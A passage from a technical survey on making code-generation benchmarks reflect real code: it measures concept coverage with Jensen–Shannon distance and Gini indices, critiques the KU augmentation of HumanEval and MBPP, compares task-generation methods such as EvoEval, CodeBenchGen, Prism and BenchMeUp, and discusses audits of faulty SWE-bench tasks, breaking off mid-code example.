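Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues measure how far a benchmark is from the target with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let P be the benchmark's mix and Q the target, each written as a list of shares that add up to 1. Let M be their average, so that mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 for each concept i. Then

D(P‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

JS distance = √[½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ more. A concept with zero share in a mix adds nothing to that mix's sum. Comparing P and Q with their average instead of with each other avoids dividing by zero when the benchmark lacks a concept. With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no concepts in common.

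Suppose a benchmark's shares of three concepts are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the target is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The average is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05), and the divergences are

D(P‖M) = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.090

D(Q‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.045

Half their sum is about 0.068, and the square root of that is about 0.26. The missing concept contributes 0.05 of the 0.068, although it makes up only a tenth of the target.

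A distance of 0.26 is hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues use a simpler measure, total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Here it is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the benchmark's weight would have to move to other concepts to match the target.

Both measures describe the benchmark as a whole, while the Gini index concerns one KU at a time. To calculate it, researchers sort the tasks from fewest instances of the KU to most and plot the running share of instances against the running share of tasks. If every task has the same number of instances, the plot is a straight diagonal line. The index is the area between that line and the actual curve, divided by the area under the line. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues found values of 0.27 for string manipulation and 0.32 for exception handling in the real projects, compared with more than 0.85 in both benchmarks.

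Part of that contrast comes from comparing whole files with tiny functions. Suppose every file in a project contains 20 functions, three of which handle one exception each. Exception handling is then spread evenly across files, so the index is 0 when counted by file, but it is 0.85 when counted by function. Cutting the real code into pieces as short as the benchmark solutions would make the comparison fairer.

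### How close the augmented benchmarks came

After Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues added their 440 generated tasks, HumanEval's Jensen–Shannon distance from the real projects fell from 0.335 to 0.118, and MBPP's fell from 0.319 to 0.122. These are reductions of about 65% and 62%. In terms of total variation, the published shares for HumanEval imply a drop from about 0.24 to 0.08. Individual concepts fared very differently (all figures are percentages of KU instances):

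| Knowledge unit | Real projects | HumanEval | Augmented HumanEval | MBPP | Augmented MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 29.06 | 40.21 | 30.79 | 36.89 | 32.10 |
| Functions | 10.73 | 4.02 | 7.23 | 18.14 | 11.60 |
| Object-oriented programming | 8.17 | 0.00 | 8.26 | 0.00 | 7.24 |
| Exception handling | 4.02 | 0.10 | 4.52 | 0.02 | 3.58 |
| String manipulation | 2.24 | 2.35 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
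| Networking | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Data structures | 1.20 | 4.55 | 3.65 | 2.83 | 2.95 |
| Concurrency | 0.41 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Context managers | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Closures | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

After augmentation, object-oriented programming and exception handling were close to their targets in both benchmarks. String manipulation in HumanEval, however, fell from almost exactly its target to less than half of it, because the new solutions contain relatively little string handling. If the target is right, string manipulation is now a gap in HumanEval.

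One fixed set of new tasks can't suit both HumanEval and MBPP, because MBPP has nearly six times as many original tasks. In HumanEval, concurrency, context managers and closures each reached roughly two and a half to three times their target. The same tasks came out about right in MBPP, where the larger number of original tasks diluted them. Networking came fairly close to its target in HumanEval but reached barely a quarter of it in MBPP.

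The overall distance is a poor measure of whether a benchmark covers rare concepts. Before augmentation, object-oriented programming and exception handling accounted for just over half of HumanEval's divergence from real code (the square of the distance), and concurrency for about 2%. Raising only the first two to their target shares would have reduced the distance from 0.335 to roughly 0.22 while leaving nine concepts at zero. Removing all concurrency from the augmented HumanEval would raise its distance only from 0.118 to about 0.12. A designer who wants every concept covered therefore has to set a minimum for each one.

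### Deciding when to stop

In each round, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues added five new tasks for each of the eleven KUs, then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the benchmark's 20 shares with the 20 target shares. They stopped once the difference was not statistically significant, and they cite that result as further evidence that the augmented benchmarks closely reflect real code.

A test that finds no difference doesn't show that two things are the same, because it may have had too little data, and 20 pairs of numbers is very little. This test is also a poor fit for the question. It ranks the differences by size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones, so overshoots and shortfalls can cancel out. Suppose the target shares of four concepts are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a benchmark has 50%, 20%, 25% and 5%. The differences are +10, −10, +5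 and −5, so the ranks balance exactly and the test finds no evidence of a mismatch. Some cancelling is inevitable because both sets of shares add up to about 100%.

For the original HumanEval, the ranks of the positive and negative differences in the published shares add up to 91 and 119, which gives a p-value of about 0.6. This is far from significant, yet the study reports a significant difference for both original benchmarks. Rounding can't explain such a large discrepancy. On these figures, the rule would have stopped the process before anyone wrote a task. For the augmented HumanEval, the sums are 133 and 77 and the p-value is about 0.3, so the augmented benchmark shows slightly more sign of a mismatch than the original. The fall in Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't depend on the test and is much better evidence that the mix improved.

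It would be safer to fix the number of tasks, or an acceptable distance, in advance. Shi and colleagues did this with quotas when they picked 300 candidate tasks from their 14,603 coding sessions. A category with 10% of the sessions, for example, got a quota of 30. At each step, their algorithm chose the session that most reduced the remaining shortfalls across six kinds of label, such as type of task and technical domain. The candidates' total variation distance from the full set was at most 0.023 on any of the six, while the pooled SWE-bench tasks' distances ranged from 0.23 to 0.79. Those distances are for the candidates before further screening cut them to 129. The screening excluded requests that needed systems the researchers couldn't reproduce, such as services requiring a login, and this rule seems especially likely to exclude network and database tasks.

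### What frequency leaves out

A benchmark that perfectly matched real code might still be unrepresentative, because a concept's frequency isn't the same as its importance. Operators make up 29% of instances in the real projects, but a model that can write Python at all rarely fails because of them. Concurrency makes up only 0.41%, but a mistake there can corrupt data intermittently and take days to trace. If one concept comes up in 20% of jobs and a mistake takes an hour to fix, while another comes up in 1% of jobs and a mistake takes 100 hours, a model equally likely to get either wrong will lose five times as many hours to the rarer concept on average.

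A benchmark can match real code in its instance counts and still weight the KUs differently, because its score depends on tasks. Each of the eleven KUs received about 40 new tasks, so in the augmented HumanEval, which has 604 tasks, the new tasks on closures and those on object-oriented programming each count for about 6.6% of the score. In real code, object-oriented programming has more than 150 times as many instances as closures. The augmented benchmark reproduces that imbalance fairly well in its instance counts, because a solution built on classes has many instances of the object-oriented KU. But the score weights the two sets of new tasks equally, much as PythonSaga does with its concepts.

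A benchmark can match real code in one respect and not in another. *DevEval* (2024) used 500 projects as its target. In those projects, 73.8% of functions depend on other code in the same project, and the benchmark's tasks have the same proportion. HumanEval has no such functions, and the 440 new tasks are self-contained too. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out dependencies between classes and modules, and defend the focus on language features as a first step. That is reasonable, but the benchmark can then be called representative only in its language features.

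Real code is probably most useful for deciding which concepts a benchmark should include. Researchers can then choose the number of tasks per concept based on how precisely they want to measure each one, which favours roughly equal numbers, and apply weights afterwards. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks on classes and 30% of those on concurrency. Its average is 60% with equal weights, but 87% with weights of 95% and 5% taken from real code. If the benchmark publishes the pass rate for each concept, readers can choose the weights that fit their own work.

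## Methods for generating tasks on missing concepts

Each task for a missing concept needs a description, a reference solution and tests that agree with one another. People wrote the HumanEval and MBPP tasks by hand, but most newer projects leave much of the writing to a language model (the author model, as distinct from the evaluated models). These projects differ mainly in their starting material, which may be a file of real code, an existing task, or only a concept and a level of difficulty.

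### From a source file to a task

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues used real code to generate tasks for the ten KUs that HumanEval and MBPP lack, plus exception handling. For each KU, they selected the files from their 30 Python projects that had at least two instances of it. They worked through these files from most instances to fewest because they expected files with many instances to show richer and more realistic uses of the KU. They used a different file for each task.

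This ranking places a long file with 60 exception handlers above a short one with 20, even if the short one uses them in more varied ways. The list also includes test files, which tend to repeat one pattern many times. A file with 200 tests that each use a `with` statement to check for an error would rank very high for context managers, although it shows only one way of using them. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that counting instances ignores which of a KU's capabilities a file uses.

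The researchers put the file into a prompt, together with the KU's definition and its list of capabilities. These were their main instructions to the author model, GPT-4o-mini:

- The task must require the KU and involve different capabilities of it.
- It can use at most three functions from the file.
- Inputs must be basic data types, with no objects from the project's own classes.
- The output must be numerical.
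- The objective must have at least six to eight sub-goals, each with only one correct way to implement it. The sub-goals must not name the built-in functions that a solution needs.

They also asked for medium to hard tasks, which makes results harder to compare with those on HumanEval's mostly easy ones.

Basic data types allow the tests to run on any machine without the original project. The detailed sub-goals probably help with marking, since they make a model less likely to fail merely because it read the description differently.

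GPT-4o-mini writes the description, the solution and five test cases in a single reply, in a fixed JSON format. The researchers wrote one example task per KU to show the format. They used a single reply to keep the solution and tests consistent with the description, but the same misunderstanding can then affect all three. Suppose the description asks for a list without duplicates, but the solution also sorts the list and the expected outputs are sorted. The solution would pass the tests, but a correct answer that keeps the original order would fail them.

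Each draft then goes through four checks. GPT-4o judges whether the solution fits the description, and the KU detector checks that the solution contains at least one instance of the KU. A script runs the solution to check for crashes, then runs the tests. These checks mostly compare parts of the task with each other, so they can miss errors that the parts share. If a draft fails, GPT-4o-mini gets the same prompt again, up to five times, before the process moves on to the next file. The prompt doesn't explain why the draft failed, so the retry relies on the randomness of the model's output to produce a better one.

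At five valid tasks per KU in each round, the 440 tasks work out at eight rounds.

### A published example

One of the tasks Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues publish is about concurrency. Given a prompt with the concurrency KU's four capabilities, GPT-4o-mini responded with the function `async_data_processing`, which has to double every number in a list and add up the results, working on the numbers concurrently.

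The sub-goals spell out how to do this. The solver has to check that the input is a list of integers, write a helper function that doubles a number, and create an empty list for the results. The next steps are to set up a `ThreadPoolExecutor` (a tool from `concurrent.futures` that shares out jobs among a pool of threads), submit one job per number, collect the results, add them up and return the total. In condensed form, the reference solution does this:

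```python
def process_data(n):
    return n * 2

def async_data_processing(numbers):
    with ThreadPoolExecutor() as pool:
        jobs = [pool.submit(process_data, n) for n in numbers]
        return sum(job.result() for job in jobs)
```

The published test gives the function [1, 2, 3] and expects 12, because the three jobs return 2, 4 and 6.

GPT-4o-mini followed most of the instructions. The input is a plain list, the output is a number and there are eight sub-goals. But the sub-goals name `ThreadPoolExecutor`, which goes against the spirit of the rule about built-in functions, and they prescribe the design almost line by line, so a model that follows them doesn't have to decide how to divide the work or which concurrency tool to use. The jobs also share no data, so the task doesn't test whether a model can handle two threads changing the same data at once, which is what makes threads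 difficult in practice.

Two errors also got past the checks. The task's function header declares that the function returns a list of integers, but in the description and solution it returns a single number. The reference solution also never checks its input, although that is the first sub-goal.

The example task seems to keep very little of the real code. The example doesn't include its source file, and doubling a list of numbers could come from almost any program. The published task on object-oriented programming is closer to ordinary software. It checks a list of products for discounted prices higher than the original price, and its source file seems to have come from an online shop. It also returns text, despite the instruction to produce a numerical output. Starting from a real file can make a task more realistic, but how much it helps varies a lot from task to task.

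The rules also suit some concepts better than others. Closures and generators work well with basic inputs and outputs. A networking task normally needs something to connect to, but Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues wanted tests that run without special setup, so the author model has to start a small server inside the solution, fake the connection, or reduce the task to something like checking an address.

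### Rephrasing problems by hand

To build PythonSaga, Yadav and colleagues took five problems for each concept from GeeksForGeeks and LeetCode: one that the site rated easy, two medium and two hard. They rewrote every problem as an everyday situation, without using AI tools, and added a full description of the input and output formats with examples.

In one of the original problems, the solver has to find the longest stretch of a string in which no character repeats. In the rewritten version, the string becomes a row of cars at a show, and no two cars in the stretch can be the same brand. Both can be solved by the same method. A program can move along the row, recording the last position of each brand, and when a brand repeats within the current stretch, restart the stretch just after the earlier car. For the row Audi, Ford, Kia, Ford, Fiat, Audi, the answer is 4, from Kia to the second Audi.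 The rewriting is meant to prevent models from simply recognising a familiar problem.

The finished tasks average 3.7 tests each. GPT-4 scored 12.43% on pass@1 and 33.11% on pass@10, and the best open model, a version of Code Llama, scored 4.05% on pass@1. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed to these low scores, because Yadav and colleagues also chose mostly medium and hard problems. Testing the same models on the original wording would have separated the two effects.

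Working by hand gives designers good control over the concept, but only if the source sites, which favour algorithm puzzles, have suitable problems. Designers can avoid this limit by inventing tasks from scratch, as in *CodeEval*, which includes problems that require whole classes as well as single functions. The main drawback is the time required. At an hour per task, which is probably optimistic for a task with a checked solution and good tests, one person would need eleven working weeks to write 440 tasks.

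### Transforming existing tasks

An author model can also start from a task that already works. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, used GPT-4 to turn HumanEval tasks into a new set of benchmarks called EvoEval. One of the originals asks for the number of vowels in a string. GPT-4 rewrote it in five ways that change what the program has to do:

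- Difficult adds requirements, such as a custom list of vowels.
- Creative puts the ideas into an unusual story, in this case a function that creates an alias.
- Subtle makes a small change, such as counting only lowercase vowels.
- Combine merges two tasks. The vowel task and one about planets became a task that returns the vowels in planets' names, sorted by the planets' order from the sun.
- Tool Use supplies helper functions, such as one that checks whether a letter is a vowel.

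Each of these has 100 tasks. Two more sets, Verbose and Concise, each contain reworded versions of all 164 HumanEval tasks without changing the underlying problems, which brings the total to 828.

GPT-4 then writes a solution and a set of test inputs, and a script runs the solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs. GPT-4 uses these to add or correct the examples in the description, then writes a second solution from the revised version. If the two solutions give different outputs, the description may be ambiguous, so GPT-4 rewrites it and the process repeats. Xia and colleagues checked every task by hand at the end and added more tests. Comparing two solutions gives better protection against unclear descriptions than the KU pipeline, where GPT-4o-mini writes only one solution per draft, although GPT-4 could still misread a description the same way twice.

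Across 51 models, scores were on average 39.4% lower on EvoEval than on HumanEval, with drops for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%. The ranking of the models also changed. Some of the drop comes from deliberately making the tasks harder. GPT-4 and the other leading models solved about 85% of HumanEval but around half of EvoEval's Difficult set.

This method is weak at filling concept gaps because the new tasks inherit the concepts of the old ones. A vowel-counting task with extra requirements is still about strings and loops. No HumanEval solution starts a thread, so merging two HumanEval tasks does not steer GPT-4 toward a task that needs one. Combine narrows the choice further by pairing only tasks with the same input types. Designers could write a transformation that targets a concept, for example by moving a task's data into a file that the program has to read. Xia and colleagues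 say their method can accept new kinds of transformation, but none of their seven targets a language feature.

*InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, explicitly aims for novelty. It starts from MBPP and LeetCode problems and has GPT-4o either change one problem or combine several. In one case, summing a list became summing a list with other lists nested to any depth. GPT-4o writes three versions each time, and the system keeps the two least similar to the existing tasks. The system also runs GPT-4o's solutions and returns the results with the full history of earlier attempts, so GPT-4o can correct its mistakes. Each set of about 1,000 tasks took 13 to 27 hours to produce, and people found 96% to 98% of the tasks they sampled fully correct.

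To measure novelty, Garg and colleagues convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar descriptions lie close together. With n old tasks, m new ones and d numbers per description,

novelty = (d/m) Σᵢ log(νᵢ / ρᵢ) + log(n / (m − 1))

where νᵢ is the distance from new task i to its k-th nearest old task, and ρᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest new task. They use k = 4. Novelty is high if the new tasks lie far from the old ones compared with the distances among themselves. This is a nearest-neighbour estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues' Jensen–Shannon distance also uses, but here it compares the wording of tasks instead of their concepts. The car-show problem could score as novel even though its solution is the same as the original's. A task that adds a thread to a familiar exercise could score low.

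Garg and colleagues also found that removing tasks GPT-4o couldn't solve made the set less novel. They think the most novel problems are the hardest for the model because they are the furthest from what it has learned. If so, automatic filters are a particular problem for filling coverage gaps, because the author model may be weak on the same rare concepts that the benchmark lacks. The filters would then discard the harder tasks on those concepts and keep the simple ones. The KU pipeline has the same weakness, since it also keeps only drafts whose solution passes.

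Designers can use similar rewriting to fill other kinds of gaps. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026), for instance, uses it to fill in missing levels of difficulty.

### Turning real code into tasks

Unlike the KU pipeline, which uses the real file only as inspiration, *CodeBenchGen* keeps as much of the real code as it can. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub code, and downloaded the files they came from. After discarding functions without a working link and those that read or write data, they had 4,079 functions from 408 repositories.

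GPT-4 first edits the code so that it runs by itself, with instructions to remove as little as possible. It might write a small class to replace one from elsewhere in the project, swap a call to an outside service for a fake connection, or put the contents of a file into a string. It then writes at least three tests. If the original function fails them, GPT-4 can correct the function, the surrounding code or the tests, in up to three rounds. Finally, it describes what the function should do, and GPT-3.5 adds more tests. Xie and colleagues used a second model here to reduce the influence of any one model.

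Three rounds of debugging raised the number of functions that passed their tests from 1,260 to 2,343. A last round of checks removed tasks that failed in a shared environment or could do damage, which left 1,931, or 47% of the original functions. These tasks use 293 libraries, compared with four in HumanEval and twelve in MBPP. GPT-4 had the highest pass@1 of the 12 models tested, at 37.21%. In a trial with 64 of the tasks, computer science graduate students solved 34.4% on their first submission and 81.3% after revisions, so most of the failures don't seem to come from impossible tasks.

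But the method removes some of the concepts that HumanEval and MBPP lack. The initial filter discards functions that read or write data, and a later one discards code that makes lasting changes. When GPT-4 replaces a file with a string, the solver no longer has to open, read and properly close the file. The 293 libraries therefore don't imply good coverage of file handling, networking or databases. The method should preserve classes, decorators and exceptions much better, because they don't depend on anything outside the program.

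Xie and colleagues sampled functions at random, so the mix of concepts in their tasks reflects the mix in CodeSearchNet, apart from what the filters remove. A designer who wanted tasks on generators could first run a KU detector on the functions and convert only those that contain generators. This would combine the KU pipeline's control over concepts with code that people wrote for a real purpose.

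### Searching over concepts and difficulty

The methods so far produce a fixed set of tasks. *Prism* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2025) instead generates tasks during the evaluation and uses the model's results to choose the next tasks. It covers ten concepts, including recursion, sorting and error handling, and five levels of difficulty from very easy to very hard. Each node in the search combines one or more concepts with a difficulty level, such as loops and recursion at medium difficulty.

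At each node, GPT-4o-mini writes a puzzle in the style of LeetCode. The evaluated model writes both the tests and a solution, and tries to repair the solution if it fails. The system then updates the node's value v with

v_new = v_old + α(r − v_old)

where r is the reward from this attempt and α controls how quickly the value changes.

To choose the next node, Prism uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. It compares nodes by a score that rises with their value but also gives a bonus to nodes that it has rarely visited:

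score = v + C √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of visits to the node, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C sets the size of the bonus. This is the standard form of the rule, called UCB1. Without the bonus, the search could keep returning to the first promising area and miss better ones. Prism also occasionally picks a node at random.

The search has three phases. In the first, the model earns rewards for success, with more for harder tasks, so the search moves on to harder combinations for as long as the model can solve them. In the second, the system starts from the nodes with low values and rewards failure:

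r = λ(1 − s) + γa + βf

where s is the share of tests passed, a is the number of attempts, and f is 1 if the model needed outside help and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses the weights λ, γ and β. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.2, a model that passes a quarter of the tests after three attempts and with help produces a reward of 0.75 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.25. If the node's value was 0.5 and α is 0.5, it rises to 0.875, and the search becomes more likely to return there. In the third phase, Prism generates several different tasks for each weak node, to check whether the model fails consistently or just had trouble with one puzzle.

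Majdinasab and colleagues tested five models three times each. In the first phase, the search reached 150 nodes for GPT-4o but only 50 for Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely got past basic concepts at easy levels.

The results for individual concepts are less convincing. At the hard and very hard levels, GPT-4o's failure rate is 66% or 67% for all ten concepts. At the medium level, GPT-4o-mini's failure rate is 53% for nine of the ten. A model is unlikely to be equally bad at sorting, recursion and error handling. A more plausible explanation is that most of the harder tasks combine several concepts, and each failure counts against every concept in the task. The search can find combinations that a model struggles with, but it would need tasks on single concepts to identify the cause.

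Prism also isn't designed to fill the gaps in HumanEval. Of its ten concepts, only error handling matches one of the eleven KUs that Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues targeted. A benchmark designer could change the list of concepts, but the evaluated models would still face different tasks, so their pass rates wouldn't be directly comparable. To augment a benchmark, the designer would have to save the tasks from the search and give every model the same set. Those tasks would be biased against whichever models guided the search. *AutoDataBench* (2026) could have the same bias, because its agents write tasks aimed at a particular model's weaknesses.

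*VeriEquivBench* (2025) combines concepts without a search. It labels problems from a Chinese programming site with more than 500 tags for subject areas, data structures and algorithms, then creates new problems from new combinations of tags. The mix of concepts therefore doesn't depend on any evaluated model's results, but the tags still describe algorithm problems rather than language features.

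### Agents that work from a specification

Several systems from 2026 use agents for more of the process. Agents are language models that can search the web, run commands and respond to the results. In *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026), a researcher describes the desired benchmark in ordinary language, and agents find and build the tasks. Bouzenia and Pradel tried it on four kinds of software engineering work, including fixing bugs in Java projects.

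A language model first turns the description into explicit rules. For the bug-fixing benchmark, it defined "popular" projects as those with at least 100 stars on GitHub and required each fix to change both the program and its tests. It also wrote a construction plan requiring the tests to fail on the faulty version, pass on the fixed one, and fail again when the fix is removed. Search agents then looked for suitable fixes. Other agents built the tasks, and the system reran their scripts in a fresh environment to make sure that nothing depended on the agents' setup.

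The agents built 198 of the 200 requested tasks, and each took an average of 36 minutes and cost an average of $0.79. Bouzenia and Pradel found that 180 of them met every requirement. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, given the same specifications, delivered 200 tasks, but only 10 met every requirement. The explicit rules probably explain part of this difference, since agents without such rules disagreed about basic questions such as what counts as a bug.

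BenchMeUp doesn't select tasks by programming concept, but a researcher could ask for fixes to threaded code, for example. The researcher would then have to decide whether the program only needs to import `threading` or whether the bug has to involve two threads interfering with each other. At $0.79 each, 440 tasks would cost about $350, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

BenchCraft, described in *Specification-Driven Benchmarking for Automated Program Repair From Static Corpora to Executable Specifications* (2026), offers tighter control over the mix of tasks. The designer specifies the type of fault, the difficulty and the limits on the overall mix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a faulty function, a correct version and tests. A separate program accepts or rejects them by fixed rules, and another rejects duplicates and tasks that would unbalance the mix. Unlike the KU pipeline, BenchCraft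 sends the model the reason a draft was rejected. In three runs with a target of 36 tasks each, it accepted 33, 35 and 34. By its own checks, all 102 matched the requested type of fault, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the faults resemble those in real software.

Fixed quotas cover categories more reliably than random sampling. *SWE-Journey* (2026) chose 30 starting tasks from two versions of SWE-bench, each time taking the one that added the most subject areas not yet covered. It then sampled from a list of 20 categories to vary the type of work. The final set of 30 still had no tasks on documentation and only two on testing. Such gaps are expected from random sampling, since 30 draws from 20 equally likely categories would miss about four of them on average.

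Agents can also save human effort without removing people from the process. For about a tenth of the tasks in *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, an agent searched the web for ideas and a person approved a shortlist before the agent built anything. Rejecting a bad idea at that stage takes less time than reviewing a finished task with its solution and tests. The agent's tasks then went through the same review as those written by people, plus a check by a native speaker.

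An agent wrote the 194 feature requests in *TensorBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a software framework for numerical computing. Adding a feature to an existing codebase is much closer to a programmer's job than a simple exercise like doubling a list of numbers. The researchers read all the descriptions, but they acknowledge that some could be too vague or impossible to carry out, and that reference solutions for a sample would have strengthened the benchmark. Without a working solution, there is less evidence that anyone can complete a task.

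### Comparing the methods

| Method | Control over the concept | Realism | Cost | Human labour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a real file (KU pipeline) | High | Varies from task to task | Low, using a small model | Example tasks and spot checks | Sub-goals give away the design |
| Rephrasing by hand (PythonSaga) | High, if source problems exist | Everyday stories around puzzles | Mostly staff time | Very high | Solutions to the originals are online |
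| Transforming tasks (EvoEval) | Low without a targeted prompt | About the same as the originals | Several model calls per task | Checking every task | New tasks keep the old concepts |
| Adapting real code (CodeBenchGen) | Depends on the code chosen | High for self-contained code | Several model calls, and half the functions fail | Low | Models may have memorised the code |
| Tree search (Prism) | High for combinations, low for single concepts | Low, mostly puzzles | New tasks for every model | Low | Models face different tasks |
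| Agents with a specification (BenchMeUp) | Depends on how precise the rules are | High if agents use real projects | $0.79 per task | Writing the specification and checking results | Vague rules let in unsuitable tasks |

The methods that keep the most real code also carry the greatest risk that a model was already trained on the answer. CodeBenchGen changes the original functions very little. On average, 83% of the variable names in the original and adapted versions overlap, and the two versions have a BLEU score for textual similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.005 for two random functions. A model trained on the original repository may have learned almost the whole reference solution. Changing the code more would reduce this risk but would also remove the details that make the code realistic.

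Using private code avoids some of this conflict. Each task in *REAP* consists of a developer's real request to a coding assistant, the code change that followed and tests that check the outcome. Because the code is private, models from other companies are unlikely to have trained on it, but outsiders can't easily inspect the tasks or repeat the results.

One advantage of transformation is that the new tasks keep roughly the same format as the old ones, so a change in score is less likely to come from an unfamiliar layout or a new way of running the tests. This holds only for some transformations, since EvoEval's Creative descriptions are on average more than twice as long as HumanEval's. However, the closer a new task stays to the original, the less likely it is to need a new concept.

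Making sure that a task is about a concept also conflicts with leaving the solver to work out how to use it. The concurrency task specifies the tool and the steps, so its intended concept is clear. The car-show problem specifies no method, so it better tests whether a model can recognise the right approach, but a solver may find an approach the designer didn't have in mind.

For the ten missing KUs, combining methods looks more promising than using any one alone. A KU detector could select real functions, people could approve the ideas before an agent builds the tasks, and fixed quotas could guarantee enough tasks for each concept. None of these projects has tried that combination. Tasks on files, databases and networking would also need a test environment with real files, a working database and a local server, which takes more work to set up than HumanEval's simple function calls.

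## Checking that a generated task, its solution and its tests are correct

A task is sound if its description, reference solution and tests agree on what counts as a correct program. The description must specify how the program should behave on every input it may receive. The reference solution must behave that way, and the tests must pass every correct program and fail every incorrect one. No finite set of tests can be sure to catch every incorrect program, because a program may fail only on inputs that the tests don't include, so designers try to make it rare for an incorrect program to pass.

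Faulty tests can lower a model's score by rejecting correct answers or raise it by accepting wrong ones. These errors are especially misleading in an augmented benchmark because all the new tasks are about the missing concepts. If a quarter of the tasks on threads are impossible to pass, a model that writes perfect threaded code scores 75% on them and appears weak at threading.

### Defects in SWE-bench

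Even benchmarks that were reviewed much more than a set of generated exercises contain many faults. In July 2026, OpenAI published its audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. Agents that could run the tests then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number could be higher.

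The defects were mainly of four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the description doesn't mention.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

In its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found a task whose description left out some of the requirements its tests checked. A developer had fixed three separate problems in `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library SymPy, and written tests for all three, but the task's description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That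 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even though three experts had reviewed each task before its release.

Models can pass broken tasks, so these tasks don't simply cap scores. If 30% of the Pro tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. The best score is 80.3%, so the model that achieved it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks probably had tests that were too weak, and on others the model may have guessed the unstated requirement or seen the original fix in training.

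### What the KU pipeline checks

SWE-bench's descriptions and tests often disagree because people wrote them for other purposes. With the KU tasks, the greater risk is a mistake that all the parts share, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them in one reply. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues combined the four automatic checks described earlier with a manual review:

| Check | What it examines | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
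|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | Description and solution | Solutions that don't do what the description asks | Faulty tests |
| KU detector | Solution | Solutions without the target KU | Wrong behaviour |
| Python's `exec` command | Solution | Syntax errors and failed imports | Crashes in functions that nothing calls |
| The task's own tests | Solution and tests | Expected outputs that differ from the solution's | Mistakes that the solution and tests share |
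| Manual review | All parts of 110 tasks | Any fault that a careful reader notices | Faults in the other 330 tasks |

The `exec` check tests little when a solution only defines functions, because `exec` creates them without running the code inside them. The task's own tests do run that code, but only on about five inputs.

The main problem is that a model can make the same mistake in both the solution and the tests. Suppose a description asks for the number of days from one date to another, counting both dates. From 3 March to 5 March, the answer should be 3. GPT-4o-mini might subtract one date from the other in the solution, get 2, and also write 2 as the expected output. The wrong solution would then pass the test, and a model that follows the description would fail.

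Only the GPT-4o judge could automatically catch a solution that departs from the description but passes its own tests. The judge receives the description and solution but not the tests, and outputs yes or no. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues don't report how many drafts it rejected or how often it was right. If 20% of drafts had this fault, and the judge caught half of them but wrongly rejected 10% of the sound drafts, about 12% of the accepted tasks would still be faulty. That would be more than 50 tasks in a set of 440. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also come from the same developer and may misinterpret a description in the same way.

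No automatic check compares the description with the tests, so even with a perfect judge, the tests could reject a correct solution. For example, the function in the published task on discounted prices must return "a list of the products with valid discount prices". Its test expects `ProductB: 150`, but returning `['ProductB']` would also fit the description and the declared return type, a list of strings. The description also requires a method that displays a product's name and price, but doesn't specify that format for the returned list.

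Two of the researchers manually reviewed ten tasks per KU together, 110 in total. They report that every description was meaningful and matched its KU, but they don't say how many solutions or tests they found faulty. Elsewhere, they write that they validated "each KU-based task" by hand, which is inconsistent with reviewing only a sample.

A clean sample of that size would be fairly strong evidence that few tasks are broken. If 11 or more of the 440 tasks were broken, a random sample of a quarter of the tasks would miss all the broken ones less than 5% of the time. But the result depends on how strictly the reviewers checked the tasks. Each of the three tasks published in the paper, including the concurrency task described earlier, has some mismatch between its parts.

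### The exception-handling example

The published exception-handling task is to turn a string of numbers separated by commas into a list, skipping anything that isn't an integer. The last of its eight sub-goals is to "log the number of valid integers parsed" in a `finally` block, which is code that Python runs whether or not an error occurred. In condensed form, the reference solution does this:

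```python
parsed_numbers = []
for substring in input_string.split(','):
    try:
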